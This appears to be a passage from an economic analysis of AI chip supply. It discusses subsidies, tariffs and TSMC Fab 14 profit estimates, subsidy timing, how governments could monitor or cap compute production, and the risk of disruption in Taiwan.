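Governments also use subsidies and tariffs to get chip factories built in their own countries. In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew estimate how these policies affect where foundries locate, using data on factory investment and on chip orders from 2004 to 2015. In their model, buyers ask several foundries for bids, and the winner charges just over what the next-best foundry would need to cover its costs, after allowing for the advantage of being near the buyer.

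The model's main example is TSMC's Fab 14, which opened in Taiwan in 2004. Building and upgrading it in the United States would have cost $1.2 billion more. Each wafer would also have cost more to make, because TSMC's running costs are about 9 percent lower in Taiwan. The table shows TSMC's total profit from 2004 to 2015, before investment costs and subsidies.

| Policies in force | Fab 14 in Taiwan | Fab 14 in the US | Difference (before rounding) |
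|---|---|---|---|
| None | $74.0 billion | $72.1 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| US export controls | $67.8 billion | $66.3 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Chinese tax breaks | $70.6 billion | $68.8 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| Both | $65.0 billion | $63.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Both, plus US tariffs | $65.0 billion | $70.9 billion | +$5.9 billion |

Zhuo and Tiew calculate that subsidies like those in the 2022 CHIPS Act would have been worth $1.3 billion, enough to cover the extra investment but not the lost profit. Their figure appears to undervalue the act's 25 percent tax credit. They multiply the credit by a 26 percent tax rate, as if it were a deduction, and get $0.5 billion. A credit comes directly off the tax bill, so on an investment of $7.8 billion it could be worth up to $1.95 billion. Total subsidies would then be about $2.7 billion, close to the $3 billion that the American site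 costs TSMC in extra investment and lost profit.

Tariffs reverse the result because they make foreign foundries' chips more expensive for American buyers. Nearly all the gain comes in the factory's later years, when its technology is old and many foreign competitors can make the same chips. The result therefore provides little information about new AI processors.

The model also assumes that buyers need a fixed number of chips at any price, so American buyers pay the whole tariff. They are less likely to do so for AI chips. Suppose American companies buy three quarters of these chips, demand everywhere has an elasticity of 1, and total supply has the earlier illustrative elasticity of 0.27. The supply available to American buyers, after accounting for demand elsewhere, then has an elasticity of about 0.7. A small tariff would raise the price American buyers pay by about 40 percent of the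 tariff and lower the price sellers receive by the other 60 percent.

Subsidies can't add capacity much faster than factories can be built. A factory started in January 2027 would normally reach full output between 2030 and 2032. Zhuo and Tiew model moving a factory from one country to another, so their results don't show how much subsidies would add to total output. While EUV machines are sold out, a subsidised American factory may get machines that would otherwise have gone to Taiwan or South Korea.

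The terms of a subsidy affect how soon companies build. In the earlier example of a $20 billion factory, the expected profit was $3 billion from building now and $6 billion from waiting a year. A subsidy of 35 percent of the cost raises the profit from building now to $10 billion and from waiting to $10.2 billion, so waiting is still slightly better. If the subsidy is only for factories started this year, waiting is worth $6 billion and building now is clearly better. A smaller subsidy with a deadline can therefore bring construction forward when a larger permanent one wouldn't.

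### Monitoring and capping compute

The concentration of the supply chain makes it easier for governments to track or limit how much compute the world is adding, which they might want to do. An inspector who could see the records of TSMC, ASML and the three main HBM makers would know about most of the world's new AI chips, and could check one company's figures against another's. For example, if a designer reported making a million B300s, memory makers should have shipped at least 288 million gigabytes of HBM for them.

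A country or company would need years and a lot of hard-to-hide equipment to escape a limit by building its own factories. Switching existing factories from phone chips or ordinary DRAM is much faster, so inspectors would have to watch those products too.

Production figures by manufacturer don't show which companies end up with the chips. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC by ordering them through a shell company. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A speaker on ChinaTalk estimated in October 2026 that they could access almost a million H100 equivalents in foreign data centres, about as much compute as all the Chinese-designed chips in China provide.

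A cap would also make cheating more profitable by raising prices. If it cut sales by 20 percent and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, the price would rise by 56 percent. Chips already installed would keep running, so even if production stopped completely at the end of 2026, about 45 million H100 equivalents would remain in use, based on the earlier estimate.

A mistaken cap would take a long time to correct, because chipmakers that had cancelled factories would have to start over once it was lifted. Governments could pay companies to finish the factories and leave them idle. That would make the cap easier to reverse but also easier to break, because the idle factories could start producing within months.

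### Dependence on Taiwan

The same concentration means that a war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the world's AI chip production. If this happened at the start of 2027 and factories elsewhere could supply only a tenth of the expected new chips, the world would end the year with about 52 million H100 equivalents instead of 112 million. Higher prices would do little to replace the lost output, since moving a design to another foundry takes years.

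TSMC's factories in Arizona offer limited protection for now because their chips have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Stratechery pointed out in January 2026. American wafers will be much more useful in an emergency once enough packaging capacity exists outside Taiwan.

Stratechery also argues that export controls could make an attack more likely. If the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China would have a reason to destroy TSMC's factories. Stratechery therefore recommends letting Nvidia sell chips to China and letting Huawei buy from TSMC, but banning sales of chipmaking tools. China would then lose its own supply if it attacked, and would find it harder to build a replacement. But the policy would give Chinese companies far more compute in the meantime.
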